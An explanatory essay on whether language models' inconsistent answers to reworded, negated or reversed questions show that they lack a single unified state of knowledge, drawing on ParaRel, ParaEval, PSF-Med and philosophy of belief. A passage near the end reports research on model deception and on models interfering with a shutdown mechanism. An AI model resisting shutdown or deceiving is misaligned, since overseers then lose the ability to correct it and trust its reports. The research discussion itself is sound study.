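# Inconsistent answers from language models as evidence against a single, unified knower

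## What it means to say that a language model knows something

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly named the actor Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

People usually explain a language model's answers as they would a person's. They say, for example, that it named Tom Cruise's mother correctly because it knows who she is. But models give incompatible answers when someone rewords a question, negates it, reverses it or reorders its answer options. Some researchers and philosophers take such failures as evidence that the everyday explanation is false, and that a model has nothing like the single, settled state that a person has about a fact. Judging that argument requires knowing roughly how a model produces an answer and stating more exactly what the everyday explanation claims.

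### How a model produces an answer

In the strict sense, a large language model is a mathematical function. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. Given "New Orleans is in", an example from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a good model puts a high probability on "Louisiana" and a low one on "banana". To get a longer text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the function again.

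The function contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, developers run it on an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which Millière and Buckner (2026) call a "highly capable but hardly useful completion engine" in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. It continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Shanahan (2022) suggests in *Talking About Large Language Models* that this is partly because a bare question followed immediately by its answer may be an unlikely sequence in published text. Plays and film scripts are common, so developers could build a simple question-answering system by inserting the user's question into a hidden script in which a knowledgeable AI agent replies to a human. Developers now make chat models mainly by fine-tuning,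 which means training the base model further on a smaller, more selective set of material, such as sample conversations and answers that people have ranked. Experimenters also use fine-tuning, for instance to teach a model invented facts in wording they control.

After training, the weights do not change in ordinary use. A model can also get facts from its context window, the text it takes as input, which includes the question, the conversation so far, and any document the user has pasted in. A fact is in the weights if the model learned it during training, and in context if the current text states it. Experiments have to separate the two, because copying an answer from the prompt does not show that the fact is in the weights.

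The program that picks each token usually samples, meaning that it draws at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens. At temperature T, a token to which the model gives probability p is chosen with probability proportional to p^(1/T), so a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and lower values shift probability towards the likelier tokens. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures an identically worded question can get different answers on different runs, so an experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of rewording must either lower the temperature or ask many times.

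Researchers can also read off the probability that the model gives to a particular answer, without sampling one. They often report its logarithm, the log-probability. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn this product into a sum. For example, a name of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has probability 0.1 and a log-probability of about −2.3. This measurement can detect a tendency too weak to show in the text. Berglund and colleagues used it to check whether the correct name, when the model did not produce it, was still more likely than a random one.

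### Explaining an answer by what the model knows

A human-analogy explanation attributes a model's output to the kind of state, such as knowing or believing, that would explain the same words from a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers use "belief" for roughly anything a person takes to be the case, whether or not she is thinking about it at the moment. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes knowledge as a belief that is true and especially well supported.

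A story by Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, shows how naturally people say that a language model knows something. Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it is Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so she asks BOT, a fictional system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Alice might now reasonably say that both Bob and BOT knew.

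Her remark describes two answers, and anyone who accepts it as an explanation can also predict answers that nobody has heard yet. In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan grants that it is easier to talk of what ChatGPT knows than to say that its "weights predispose it to emit the string XYZ when prompted with the string ABC". Talk of knowledge is also more informative. The statement about strings covers one prompt and one output, and implies nothing about any other prompt. But if Bob knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda, he should also be able to say which country lies north of Burundi, and he should correct a friend who has the two the wrong way round.

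People sometimes use a language model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked survey participants how likely a model was to answer a given question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate, so they did not treat one right answer as proof of general competence. Their revisions were regular enough that a trained text classifier could predict where they would occur. The researchers concluded that when mistakes have serious consequences, a short interaction tends to leave people overconfident about the largest models tested.

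Shanahan considers Alice's remark harmless as shorthand but misleading if she means it literally. He argues that a system could know that "Burundi" is a likely way to complete a sentence about Rwanda's southern neighbour without knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, one can know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" is not a fact that anyone could know. On his account, truth also requires something outside the text against which words can be checked. Bob can look at a map, consult someone better informed or argue the point, while a simple question-answering system can do none of this. In the 2024 note, Shanahan clarifies that he is making a claim about the proper use of words, not a metaphysical claim, and that "belief" becomes more fitting as a system gains images, tools and a body.

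Herrmann and Levinstein object to Shanahan's premise that all a bare model fundamentally does is predict sequences. Prediction is what training rewards, but a system may track the truth in order to predict text well, just as evolution rewarded reproduction and produced creatures that track the truth some of the time. The objection seems right, but it does not answer Shanahan's point about checking one's words against the world. That point has less force against systems that search the web and run code than it had against the simple chatbots of 2022.

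This dispute does not depend on whether a model's answers are consistent. A bare model whose answers never conflicted would still lack what Shanahan requires for knowledge. Conversely, someone who argues from inconsistency can accept that a system of this kind could know things, but hold that its inconsistent answers show it does not.

### The unified knower

Inconsistent answers can count against a unified knower only if that term is defined precisely, because "knows" is vague enough to fit almost any result. A unified knower is a system that has one state for each fact, however the fact is worded, and draws all its sincere answers about the fact from that state.

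This definition has three parts. First, a unified knower has one state per fact, so it does not hold one opinion about Australia's capital when answering a quiz and another when booking a flight. Second, the state it uses depends only on content, so "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital is Canberra" correspond to the same state. Third, every sincere answer comes from that state, where "sincere" excludes lies, jokes, guesses and lines spoken in a role.

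One of these commitments can fail while another holds. A phrasebook with a separate entry for each sentence lacks the link between state and content, even if its entries happen to agree. A person who answers from habit, while knowing better, has the right state but does not use it.

A unified knower's answer to a factual question depends only on its state about that fact and on the form of reply the question calls for, such as a name, a letter, or a yes or no. It must therefore give the same answer to two paraphrases that call for the same form of reply. If an examiner shuffles the options of a multiple-choice question, the knower must still choose the same option, though its letter may change.

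The remaining predictions each require a further step. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" states one fact about two people. A state that contains this fact contains both names, so the system can supply either name when a question gives the other. (To call him her *son*, the system must also know that he is male.) A state that settles whether a claim is true also settles whether its denial is true, so a unified knower that says yes to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" must say no to "Is it false that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" If the state is a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no, the degrees of confidence in the claim and its denial must add up to one.

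A system can satisfy these predictions and still be wrong. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer however the question is phrased, and is as unified as someone who is right. The system also doesn't have to draw conclusions from what it knows. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) raises the question of whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. Those are two facts, and a unified knower may have a state about one and none about the other. Some researchers require more. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) measures whether a model's answers are consistent with what they imply, and whether changing one belief also changes the beliefs it entails.

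*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, already uses this kind of consistency as a working sign of belief. It treats answers that stay the same across several related questions as what the model believes, and can then distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often. The method works only if a model is at least roughly a unified knower, since without a stable belief a statement has nothing to contradict.

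### Stored information and correct answers

Two weaker claims often go under the same words, and contradictory answers do little damage to either.

One meaning is that the model's weights contain the information. Shanahan accepts that a model "encodes", "stores" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. If Alice said that Wikipedia knew where Burundi was, she would be speaking figuratively. The comparison is useful because an encyclopedia need not be unified. It may name an actor's mother in the entry on the actor but have no entry on the mother, or give different dates in different articles. Readers conclude that the editors were careless, not that the book contained no information. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* distinguishes beliefs *of* models from knowledge *in* them.

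The other weaker claim is that the model usually answers correctly. Much of the technical literature uses "knowledge" in only this sense. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, removes the key item from a statement of a fact, gives the rest to the model, and counts the fact as mastered if the output belongs to the set of correct answers, so one success in one wording is enough. *Defining Knowledge* attributes a similar test to Petroni and colleagues, who in 2019 had models complete sentences such as "The capital of Germany is". It then raises the question of whether a model should have to get every paraphrase right. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) develop a related idea more carefully. They grant models "instrumental knowledge", defined by a certain set of abilities, and leave open how far this amounts to the knowledge of the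 world that people have.

High accuracy only loosely limits how inconsistent a model can be. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of a set of questions correctly in each of two wordings. It could get both versions right for anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent of the questions. For a unified knower that never guessed, the figure would be exactly 80 per cent, because it would get the same questions right each time. Accuracy on a single wording cannot distinguish these cases, so an experimenter has to compare the answers to both versions of each question.

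### Why a theory of belief should care about consistency

Interpretationism, an influential philosophical view that goes back to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that, by definition, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes this formulation from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman. The system's internal workings are not directly relevant, so an interpretationist can ask whether a language model has beliefs without first deciding whether it resembles a brain. Plenty of philosophers reject interpretationism, but *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) notes that many think some version or descendant of it may be viable.

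For an interpretationist, inconsistent answers are a reason to doubt that the model has the belief at all. Suppose a model affirms a claim in one wording and denies it in another. If we assume it believes the claim, we get the second answer wrong, and if we assume it disbelieves the claim, we get the first wrong. An observer can still say that the model believes the claim when asked one way and disbelieves it when asked the other, but this only records the two answers and doesn't help predict the answer to a third wording. Talk of belief then no longer has an advantage over the statement about strings. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call this kind of instability "potentially the most serious threat" to explaining language models by beliefs, desires and intentions.

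Inconsistent answers are also a problem for philosophers who identify beliefs with internal representations, even though researchers can inspect a model's internal activity directly. A representation counts as a belief only if it helps produce behaviour in the right way, and Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that it can do this unless it guides the output stably from one prompt to the next. Herrmann and Levinstein accordingly include coherence and use in their four standards for a belief-like representation, along with accuracy and uniformity across subjects. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

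Interpretationism also allows for degrees, since the predictions only have to succeed well enough. People also answer differently when a question is framed differently, and Smolin and Wilder point out that humans show all the kinds of contradiction that critics find in models.

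## When contradictory answers count as evidence

Suppose a model says yes to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and no to "Is Australia's capital Canberra?" Anyone who concludes that the model is not a unified knower is relying on an argument like this:

1. A unified knower gives equivalent questions the same answer.
2. These two questions are equivalent.
3. The model answered them differently.
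4. Nothing explains the difference except the lack of a single state about the fact.
5. So the model is not a unified knower about this fact.

The claim about unified knowers follows from the definition, provided that the answers are sincere and accurately express the knower's state. No real system meets these conditions perfectly. The serious alternative explanation is therefore a noisy unified knower, which has one state about each fact but also makes slips (random errors that do not reflect what it knows) and has response biases, such as a general tendency to say yes. A noisy unified knower will sometimes contradict itself, so contradictory answers are evidence against a unified knower only if nothing else explains the difference. Most of the work in a good experiment goes into ruling out other explanations. The conclusion also applies only to the facts tested, since a model that contradicts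 itself about Australia's capital may be consistent about France's.

### Are the questions equivalent?

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on reworded questions about facts and mathematics. They had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases, discarded any that shared 80 per cent or more of their words with the original, and used the same model to check that the rest asked for exactly the same information. A second program checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Human annotators judged about 1,250 pairs, with agreement of 92 to 98 per cent depending on the question set. A few per cent of the pairs may therefore not be equivalent, so differing answers on only a few per cent of pairs would prove little.

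Negated questions need more checking because "not" can attach to the wrong part of a sentence. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) constructed 126,756 pairs and kept 105,048 after checks on grammar, ambiguity and the scope of the negation. It did not select pairs by whether any model answered correctly, which would have biased the sample.

Two questions can have the same literal content but suggest different answers. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that Canberra is the capital?" invites a yes. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that such wording can encourage a model to agree with the questioner, and uses "Is it true that" and "Is it false that" as a more neutral pair. According to research reviewed in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025), wording can also affect what a model takes its task to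 be.

Someone defending the unified knower can appeal to such differences, but if every change of wording counts as a change of question, no pair of answers could show that a system is not unified, and calling it unified predicts nothing. The defender should say in advance what the wording suggests and which answer it favours. For example, if a negative question invites a yes, the system should wrongly answer yes more often than it wrongly answers no.

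### Did the answers really differ?

Researchers who compare answers have to decide whether "1/4" and "0.25" are the same answer and whether a refusal counts as an answer. Faghih and colleagues sorted replies to factual questions into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Two different wrong names therefore count as agreement, while a wrong name in reply to one wording of a question and "I don't know" in reply to another count as a difference. The second case is not a contradiction, because "I don't know" doesn't deny that the name is correct.

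This affects how to read their results for GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. GPT-4o's label for the original wording differed from its most common label across all wordings on 19 per cent of questions. But it declined to answer just over half of a subset of these questions, so some of the differences may be changes in whether it answered.

### Guesses, slips and insincere answers

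A model with no internal state about a fact can only guess, and conflicting guesses do not count against a unified knower. Experimenters usually control for guessing by scoring only the items that the model first answered correctly, as Faghih and colleagues do when they calculate how often correct answers flip. This works less well for yes/no questions. Suppose a model knows 60 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest at random. It will get 80 per cent right, and a quarter of those right answers will be lucky guesses. When the experimenter rewords the questions, the model will guess again on these and get half of them wrong, so 12.5 per cent of its correct first answers will flip even though it never contradicted anything it knew. Lucky guesses are much rarer when the question asks for a name.

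A unified knower that occasionally slips will also contradict itself, but only at a limited rate. Suppose it slips on 5 per cent of yes/no questions, independently each time. Its answers to an equivalent pair disagree if it slips on exactly one of the two, which has a probability of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5 per cent. In a test of 200 pairs, that would be about 19 disagreements, and chance alone would seldom produce more than 27. A much higher rate needs another explanation. If the slips were not independent, the rate could rise only slightly, to a maximum of 10 per cent if the system never slipped on both questions in a pair.

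Instead of assuming a slip rate, the experimenter can resample, which means asking the model the identical question several times to see how often its answers differ. Alternatively, she can set the temperature to zero, as Faghih and colleagues in effect did. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) describes a test that combines these approaches. It uses 30 paraphrases of each question and also varies the instruction and the sampling method, from always taking the most likely token to drawing at random at several settings.

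The right baseline depends on which answers are compared. The 9.5 per cent figure applies to two single answers. Faghih and colleagues' mismatch rate compares one answer with the most common answer across all wordings of the question. The most common answer is hardly ever a slip, so a 5 per cent slip rate would produce a mismatch rate of only about 5 per cent. The highest rates they found were about 23 per cent, in small models. GPT-4.1 had a rate of 14 per cent on SimpleQA and 3 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems. A modest slip rate could account for the mathematics figure, but the rates of 23 per cent are far above what it would produce.

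They also report that up to 48 per cent of question sets drew at least two different labels from a model. Occasional slips could produce a figure nearly that high. With ten wordings per question and an independent 5 per cent chance of a slip on each, 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, of sets would contain at least one slip.

Resampling finds random errors but not stable ones. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), four of the nine errors examined from a DeepSeek model recurred in all three extra samples, as did two of eight from a Sonnet model. This doesn't weaken the argument, because a unified knower with a false belief would also repeat its mistake.

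Printed answers can also exaggerate or hide a change in the model's probabilities. At temperature zero, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.52 in one wording and 0.48 in another will flip its answer, although the probability has barely changed. A model that goes from 0.95 to 0.55 will print the same answer both times. Comparing probabilities or log-probabilities distinguishes these cases. *Are language models rational?*, by the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three computer scientists, offers a way to turn these probabilities into a degree of belief, or credence. The experimenter asks "Is it the case that p?", adds up the probability of every way of assenting, and divides by the total probability of assenting or dissenting. If "yes" and its variants get 0.6, "no" and its variants get 0.2, and evasions get the rest, the credence is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

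A model's probabilities of answering "yes" to a claim and to its denial should add up to one. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate images from text, tested this in the AI judges that score the images. It asked each judge questions about the images in positive and negated wording, measured how far the two probabilities' total was from one, and called the average distance the complementarity error. Probabilities of 0.75 and 0.45, for example, give an error of 0.20. Paraphrases of a question should get matching probabilities. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to multiple-choice options across paraphrases and found average correlations below 0.2 in every model but one. In those models, the instability extended beyond questions on which the model was nearly undecided.

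Insincerity is harder to rule out. A model may be playing a part, pleasing the user or repeating a line, and then its answer may not express what it takes to be true. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish asserting a sentence from merely saying it. The models judged sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which is absurd as an assertion but acceptable from someone reading the first half off a worksheet. When the speaker was reading aloud, the models' acceptance of such sentences rose by an average of 40 percentage points without step-by-step reasoning and 53 with it. Models can evidently tell the two situations apart when judging a fictional speaker, but the result doesn't show which of their own answers are assertions.

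Plain questions, with no character to play and no hint of a preferred answer, remove the obvious reasons for a model to say something it doesn't believe. Its answers may still differ from its beliefs, and log-probabilities don't rule this out, because a model that has learned to deceive may give the false answer a high probability. Hofweber and colleagues accept this limit and say that their definition covers only "revealed belief", the belief a model shows in its responses.

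### How far one disagreement should shift the odds

Even with these controls, a single contradiction only makes one explanation more likely relative to another. The noisy unified knower that slips 5 per cent of the time would disagree with itself on 9.5 per cent of equivalent pairs. If, for illustration, a fragmented knower, whose information is available for some questions and not for others, would do so on 40 per cent, a disagreement is 0.40/0.095, or about 4.2, times as likely with the fragmented knower as with the unified one.

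By Bayes' theorem, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. Someone who initially thought the noisy unified knower four times as likely should, after one disagreement, consider the two about equally likely. A disagreement on a second, separate pair would put the odds at a little over 4 to 1 in favour of the fragmented knower. Reporting only the contradictions would distort the result, because each agreement is about 1.5 times as likely (0.905/0.60) from the noisy unified knower as from the fragmented one.

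The ratio is sensitive to the slip rate. If the noisy unified knower slipped 20 per cent of the time, it would disagree with itself on 32 per cent of pairs, and one disagreement would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.25. The ratio also compares only the explanations included in it, and there may be others. For example, a strong tendency to answer yes could make a model affirm both a claim and its denial without any slip.

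Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, apply the same theorem to a similar contrast between a "structured" belief, which fits with the model's answers about related facts, and a memorised answer that stands alone. Correct answers to the target question and to its neighbouring questions (nearly eight on average) raise the odds of a structured belief. But a unified knower need not answer the neighbouring questions correctly, because they concern different facts.

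### The confidence test

A defender of the noisy unified knower may reply that the model was unsure. If inconsistency comes from uncertainty, it should shrink as confidence grows. Suppose a model has one degree of confidence, c, in a claim and says yes with probability c, however the question is worded. Two answers will then disagree with probability 2c(1 − c), the same formula as for slips. The rate is 50 per cent when c is 0.5, 18 per cent when it is 0.9 and about 2 per cent when it is 0.99.

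To run the test, an experimenter sorts questions by the model's confidence and measures how much its answers differ between wordings in each group. A fragmented knower does not have to follow the curve, since it can be confident in one answer under one wording and in a different answer under another. Many confident contradictions would be hard to explain by uncertainty.

*ProSA* (2024) reports an early version of the test. It measured confidence by the probability of the most likely answer token on multiple-choice questions, and found that models were more robust to prompt changes on items where they were more confident. We would expect this trend from a noisy unified knower, but a fragmented knower might show it too, for instance if the facts it is surest of are also the ones it can recall from the most wordings. The amount of disagreement that remains among the most confident answers better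 distinguishes the two.

A model's reported confidence can change with how the request is worded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* kept each answer fixed and reworded only the request to rate how likely it was to be true. This rewording alone moved between 4.0 and 9.1 per cent of answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8. An experimenter should therefore measure confidence with several wordings, or at least not rely on just one of the two she is comparing.

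Xu and colleagues took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples and added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 per cent. This shows that 30 identical answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a firm belief. It does not refute a unified knower, because the added context was testimony, and a system with one state about a fact may change that state when others disagree.

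### Is coherence part of belief?

A model that still contradicts itself with all these controls in place is probably not a unified knower about the facts in question. It might still have beliefs about them, if beliefs can be incoherent.

Herrmann and Levinstein come close to making coherence part of what belief is. Their four criteria apply to representations inside a model. Researchers often look for these with a probe, a small separate program that learns to tell from the model's internal activity whether a sentence is true. For accuracy, the representation must be mostly right on matters where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. For coherence, it must follow logic or the laws of probability, stay the same when someone rephrases the sentence, and extend to compound sentences. For uniformity, one way of reading the representation must work across subjects, such as cities and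 numbers. For use, the model must draw on the representation to produce its output, which researchers can test by altering the representation and seeing whether the answers get worse.

Herrmann and Levinstein note that for the philosophers Davidson and Lewis, nothing counts as a belief without coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein use a looser standard, since they do not expect perfect coherence from a model any more than from a person. On this view, one contradiction does not settle whether a model has beliefs, but widespread contradictions make it less useful to describe the model as having them.

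Incoherence may also come from the probe. In earlier work, the two authors tested probes that identified true sentences with over 80 per cent accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes may have been detecting something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Coherence also does not prove that a representation is a belief, since a representation of "most Westerners believe this" could be just as coherent.

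Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as a standard that believers ought to meet. They ask whether an incoherent model is *irrational*, like a person with contradictory beliefs, or *arational*, like a toaster, in which case the standard does not apply to it. In their view, a model that has only been through pre-training is generally arational. It is trained to match text that contradicts itself, so a model that gives contradictory answers may be matching that text well. Fine-tuning for truthfulness gives the model's internal states a new aim, and a system that aims at truth should be coherent.

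Their reason comes from a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. Error here is the squared distance between each credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Someone with credence 0.7 in a claim and 0.5 in its denial has a total error of 0.34 if the claim is true and 0.74 if it is false. Lowering both credences by 0.1 makes them add up to one and reduces the total error to 0.32 and 0.72, respectively. The coherent pair is closer to the truth either way, so anyone who cares about truth has reason to prefer it.

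On this account, a model with credences of 0.7 and 0.5 is irrational but still has credences. Inconsistent answers would then refute the claim that it is a unified knower without showing that it believes nothing. This seems the better description, at least for scattered contradictions, because we still attribute beliefs to people who contradict themselves. It becomes less convincing when contradictions are so common that the supposed belief no longer predicts the model's next answer.

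Hofweber and colleagues add that when training text is contradictory, it is hard to tell whether a fine-tuned model contradicts itself because it fails to be rational or because it learned the text faithfully. They propose training models from scratch on text whose coherence researchers control, and say that in related work a model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent its training text was. The distinction matters for judging a model's rationality, but much less for deciding whether it is a unified knower. Conflicting texts could leave a model with one uncertain state about a fact or with several states that different wordings bring out, and the confidence test can help to distinguish these cases.

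### Testing the rival explanations

Other researchers have made similar demands of any claim that describes AI systems in human terms. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examine research on failures such as deception and self-preservation. They distinguish evidence of what a model does, evidence of what its behaviour causes, and evidence of why it behaves that way. They argue that researchers often present evidence of what a model does in language that only evidence of why it does it would justify. In one case, researchers took models' interference with a shutdown mechanism as a sign of self-preservation, but a follow-up traced much of the interference to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task.

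They recommend that researchers test plausible alternative explanations, add controls to expose false positives, vary the paraphrases and temperature, and state what result would count against their account. Scoring needs the same scrutiny, because when they re-scored the same outputs with different automated judges and cut-offs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent.

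The standard comes from work on misalignment, but it fits this argument well. "The model disagreed with itself on 23 per cent of pairs" is a report of behaviour. Explaining that behaviour by claiming that the model has no single state about these facts requires the controls for guessing, slips, bias and suggestion. The same standard applies to someone who explains a correct answer by saying that the model knows it.

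Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that looking inside a model will not be enough to identify its beliefs. A probe that finds a belief-like representation cannot yet distinguish belief from acceptance, the state of someone who treats a claim as good enough to act on without believing it, and they argue that it cannot easily reveal beliefs that are fragmented across contexts. Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by checking whether the state changes with the evidence but not with the practical stakes. Friedman and Duede want researchers to observe models in many settings, varying their training, instructions, prompts, available tools and how much of the conversation they retain.

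Herrmann and Levinstein draw nearly the opposite lesson. They doubt that researchers can find stable beliefs from behaviour alone and prefer to start inside the model, where researchers have much better access. Experiments that ask equivalent questions support Friedman and Duede to the extent that they reveal instability that a probe trained on one kind of sentence could miss. But most of these experiments vary only the prompt. A model that contradicts itself about Australia's capital in a quiz might still choose Canberra every time it books a flight for someone visiting the Australian parliament, and pairs of quiz questions would not reveal that consistency.

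## Rewording a question and reordering its answer options

Rewording a question or reordering its answer options is a simple way to test whether a model's answer depends only on the fact. Neither change affects which answer is correct, so a unified knower should make the same choice each time, but language models often don't. Much of the evidence suggests that both failures arise in the same way. A model can favour an answer for reasons unrelated to the fact, such as a familiar phrase or a place at the top of the list. This bias can determine the model's choice when the fact itself gives one answer only a slight advantage.

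### An early test with reworded statements

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested BERT, an early Google language model, and several of its relatives. These models fill in a hidden word in a sentence instead of predicting the next one. A model would be inconsistent if, for example, it filled the blank after "*Seinfeld* originally aired on" with NBC and the blank after "*Seinfeld* premiered on" with ABC.

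The ParaRel test set contains 328 sentence templates for 38 relations, such as where a person was born or which company makes a product. The researchers measured consistency on the 31 relations that allow only one correct answer. To make the task easier, they let the model choose only from names that were correct for some item in the relation, so it could answer a birthplace question only with a place. Annotators who checked a sample of the paraphrases agreed with the researchers on 95.5 per cent of them.

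The researchers measured consistency as the share of template pairs on which a model gave matching answers about the same fact. The best model, BERT-large, scored 61.1 per cent and the worst 49.8. BERT-large's score varied widely by relation, with 92 per cent on capital cities and 44 per cent on who owns what. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but its answers to other templates made the Dutch statesman native to Madagascar and a Luxembourg-born person. Madagascar may have come up because "is native to" usually describes plants and animals.

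A model can give consistent answers without knowing the facts. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation was perfectly consistent but correct only 23.1 per cent of the time. Training the smaller BERT-base to give matching answers across templates raised its consistency on new relations from 58.2 to 64.0 per cent and slightly improved its accuracy. Without the ordinary word-prediction training that accompanied this, consistency reached 80.8 per cent but accuracy fell to 16.9 per cent.

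How much BERT-large knew depends on what counts as knowing. It answered 48.1 per cent of items correctly with the standard template, 65.7 per cent with at least one template, and 29.5 per cent with all of them. For a unified knower that never slipped or guessed, these three figures would be the same. The 65.7 per cent includes some lucky guesses, since each relation had between eight and nine templates on average. On the facts that BERT-large got right at least once, more than a third of the pairs of templates gave different answers. If slips alone caused this, and two slips never produced the same wrong answer, the model would have had to slip on nearly one prompt in five.

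### How phrasing changes an answer's probability

In many multiple-choice tests, the model doesn't write an answer. A program computes the log-probability of each option's text as a continuation of the question and treats the option with the highest value as the model's choice. But each log-probability applies to one exact wording, and the same answer can be worded in many ways.

Suppose the question is why a puddle disappears on a hot day. A model gives "It evaporates" a probability of 0.4, "The water evaporates" 0.3, "The liquid turns to vapour" 0.1 and "It soaks into the ground" 0.2, so 80 per cent of its probability is on evaporation. If the test happens to word the correct option as "The liquid turns to vapour", its log-probability is −2.3, against −1.6 for "It soaks into the ground", and the program marks the model wrong. Long answers are also at a disadvantage, because each extra token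 multiplies the probability by a number below one. Test designers often correct for this by dividing the log-probability by the answer's length, but that doesn't help when the wording is short and unusual.

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* by training one set of models on English documents and another on a machine translation of the same documents into Spanish, so that both would learn the same facts. On a test of school science, their smallest English model scored 5.3 points higher than its Spanish counterpart by log-probability. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens widened the gap to 8 points. When the models had to write out their answers, they scored 33.1 and 33.2 per cent. The English model's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the scoring, although both models got about two-thirds of the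 written answers wrong, so the test might miss a real difference.

When the researchers then replaced only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase, accuracy rose by 5 to 14 points, depending on the model and the test. Replacing only the wrong options lowered it by a similar amount. Some of this effect is guaranteed, because picking the most probable of several wordings favors that option regardless of the model's knowledge. The researchers' method, ParaEval, avoids the problem by scoring up to six wordings of every option and using the highest score for each. In the puddle example, evaporation would win by 0.4 to 0.2. In their tests, ParaEval reduced the gaps between models trained on the same content to less than one point. They also report similar sensitivity to phrasing in open models with 70 and 120 billion weights.

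ParaEval uses the best wording because Janeiro and colleagues want to know whether the model knows a fact "in any form, not whether it knows it in every form". This tests whether the information is in the weights. A fragmented knower that could reach a fact through only one phrasing would pass as easily as a unified one. ParaEval therefore gives good reason not to infer ignorance from a low score on one wording, but a high ParaEval score is no evidence that a single state underlies the answers to all the wordings.

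### Rewording questions about X-rays

The ParaEval experiments changed the wording of the answers. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) instead reworded the questions, and tested models that answer questions about chest X-rays. Such a model might say no to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and yes to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?", even though a pneumothorax is a collapsed lung.

GPT-4 wrote paraphrases of 26,850 questions, and a second model discarded any whose answer could differ from the original's for some possible X-ray, leaving 92,856. A model from another company gave the same result as the second model on 91.6 per cent of a sample of 500.

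On X-rays from a Boston hospital, the share of paraphrases that changed a model's yes/no answer (the flip rate) ranged from 3.3 per cent to 36.8 per cent. Faulty paraphrases could account for much of the lowest rate but not the highest. The rates also depend on which questions are used and how flips are counted. Google's MedGemma-4B, for example, has a flip rate of 6.7 per cent in this comparison and 18.2 per cent in a separate analysis of questions about whether a condition is present.

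That separate analysis also shows how a model can be consistent for the wrong reason. The larger MedGemma-27B changed its answer on only 9.4 per cent of questions, half as often as the 4B version. But when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a plain grey image, the larger model gave the same answer 85 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the smaller one. Some of its consistency may come from paying little attention to the picture, much as the ParaRel baseline was consistent because it ignored the subject of the sentence.

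The researchers traced some of MedGemma-4B's flips to an internal feature that responded to formality. They found it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate features. The feature was strongly active for questions such as "Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?" and much less active for "Does this show a big heart?" When it was active, the model was more likely to answer no.

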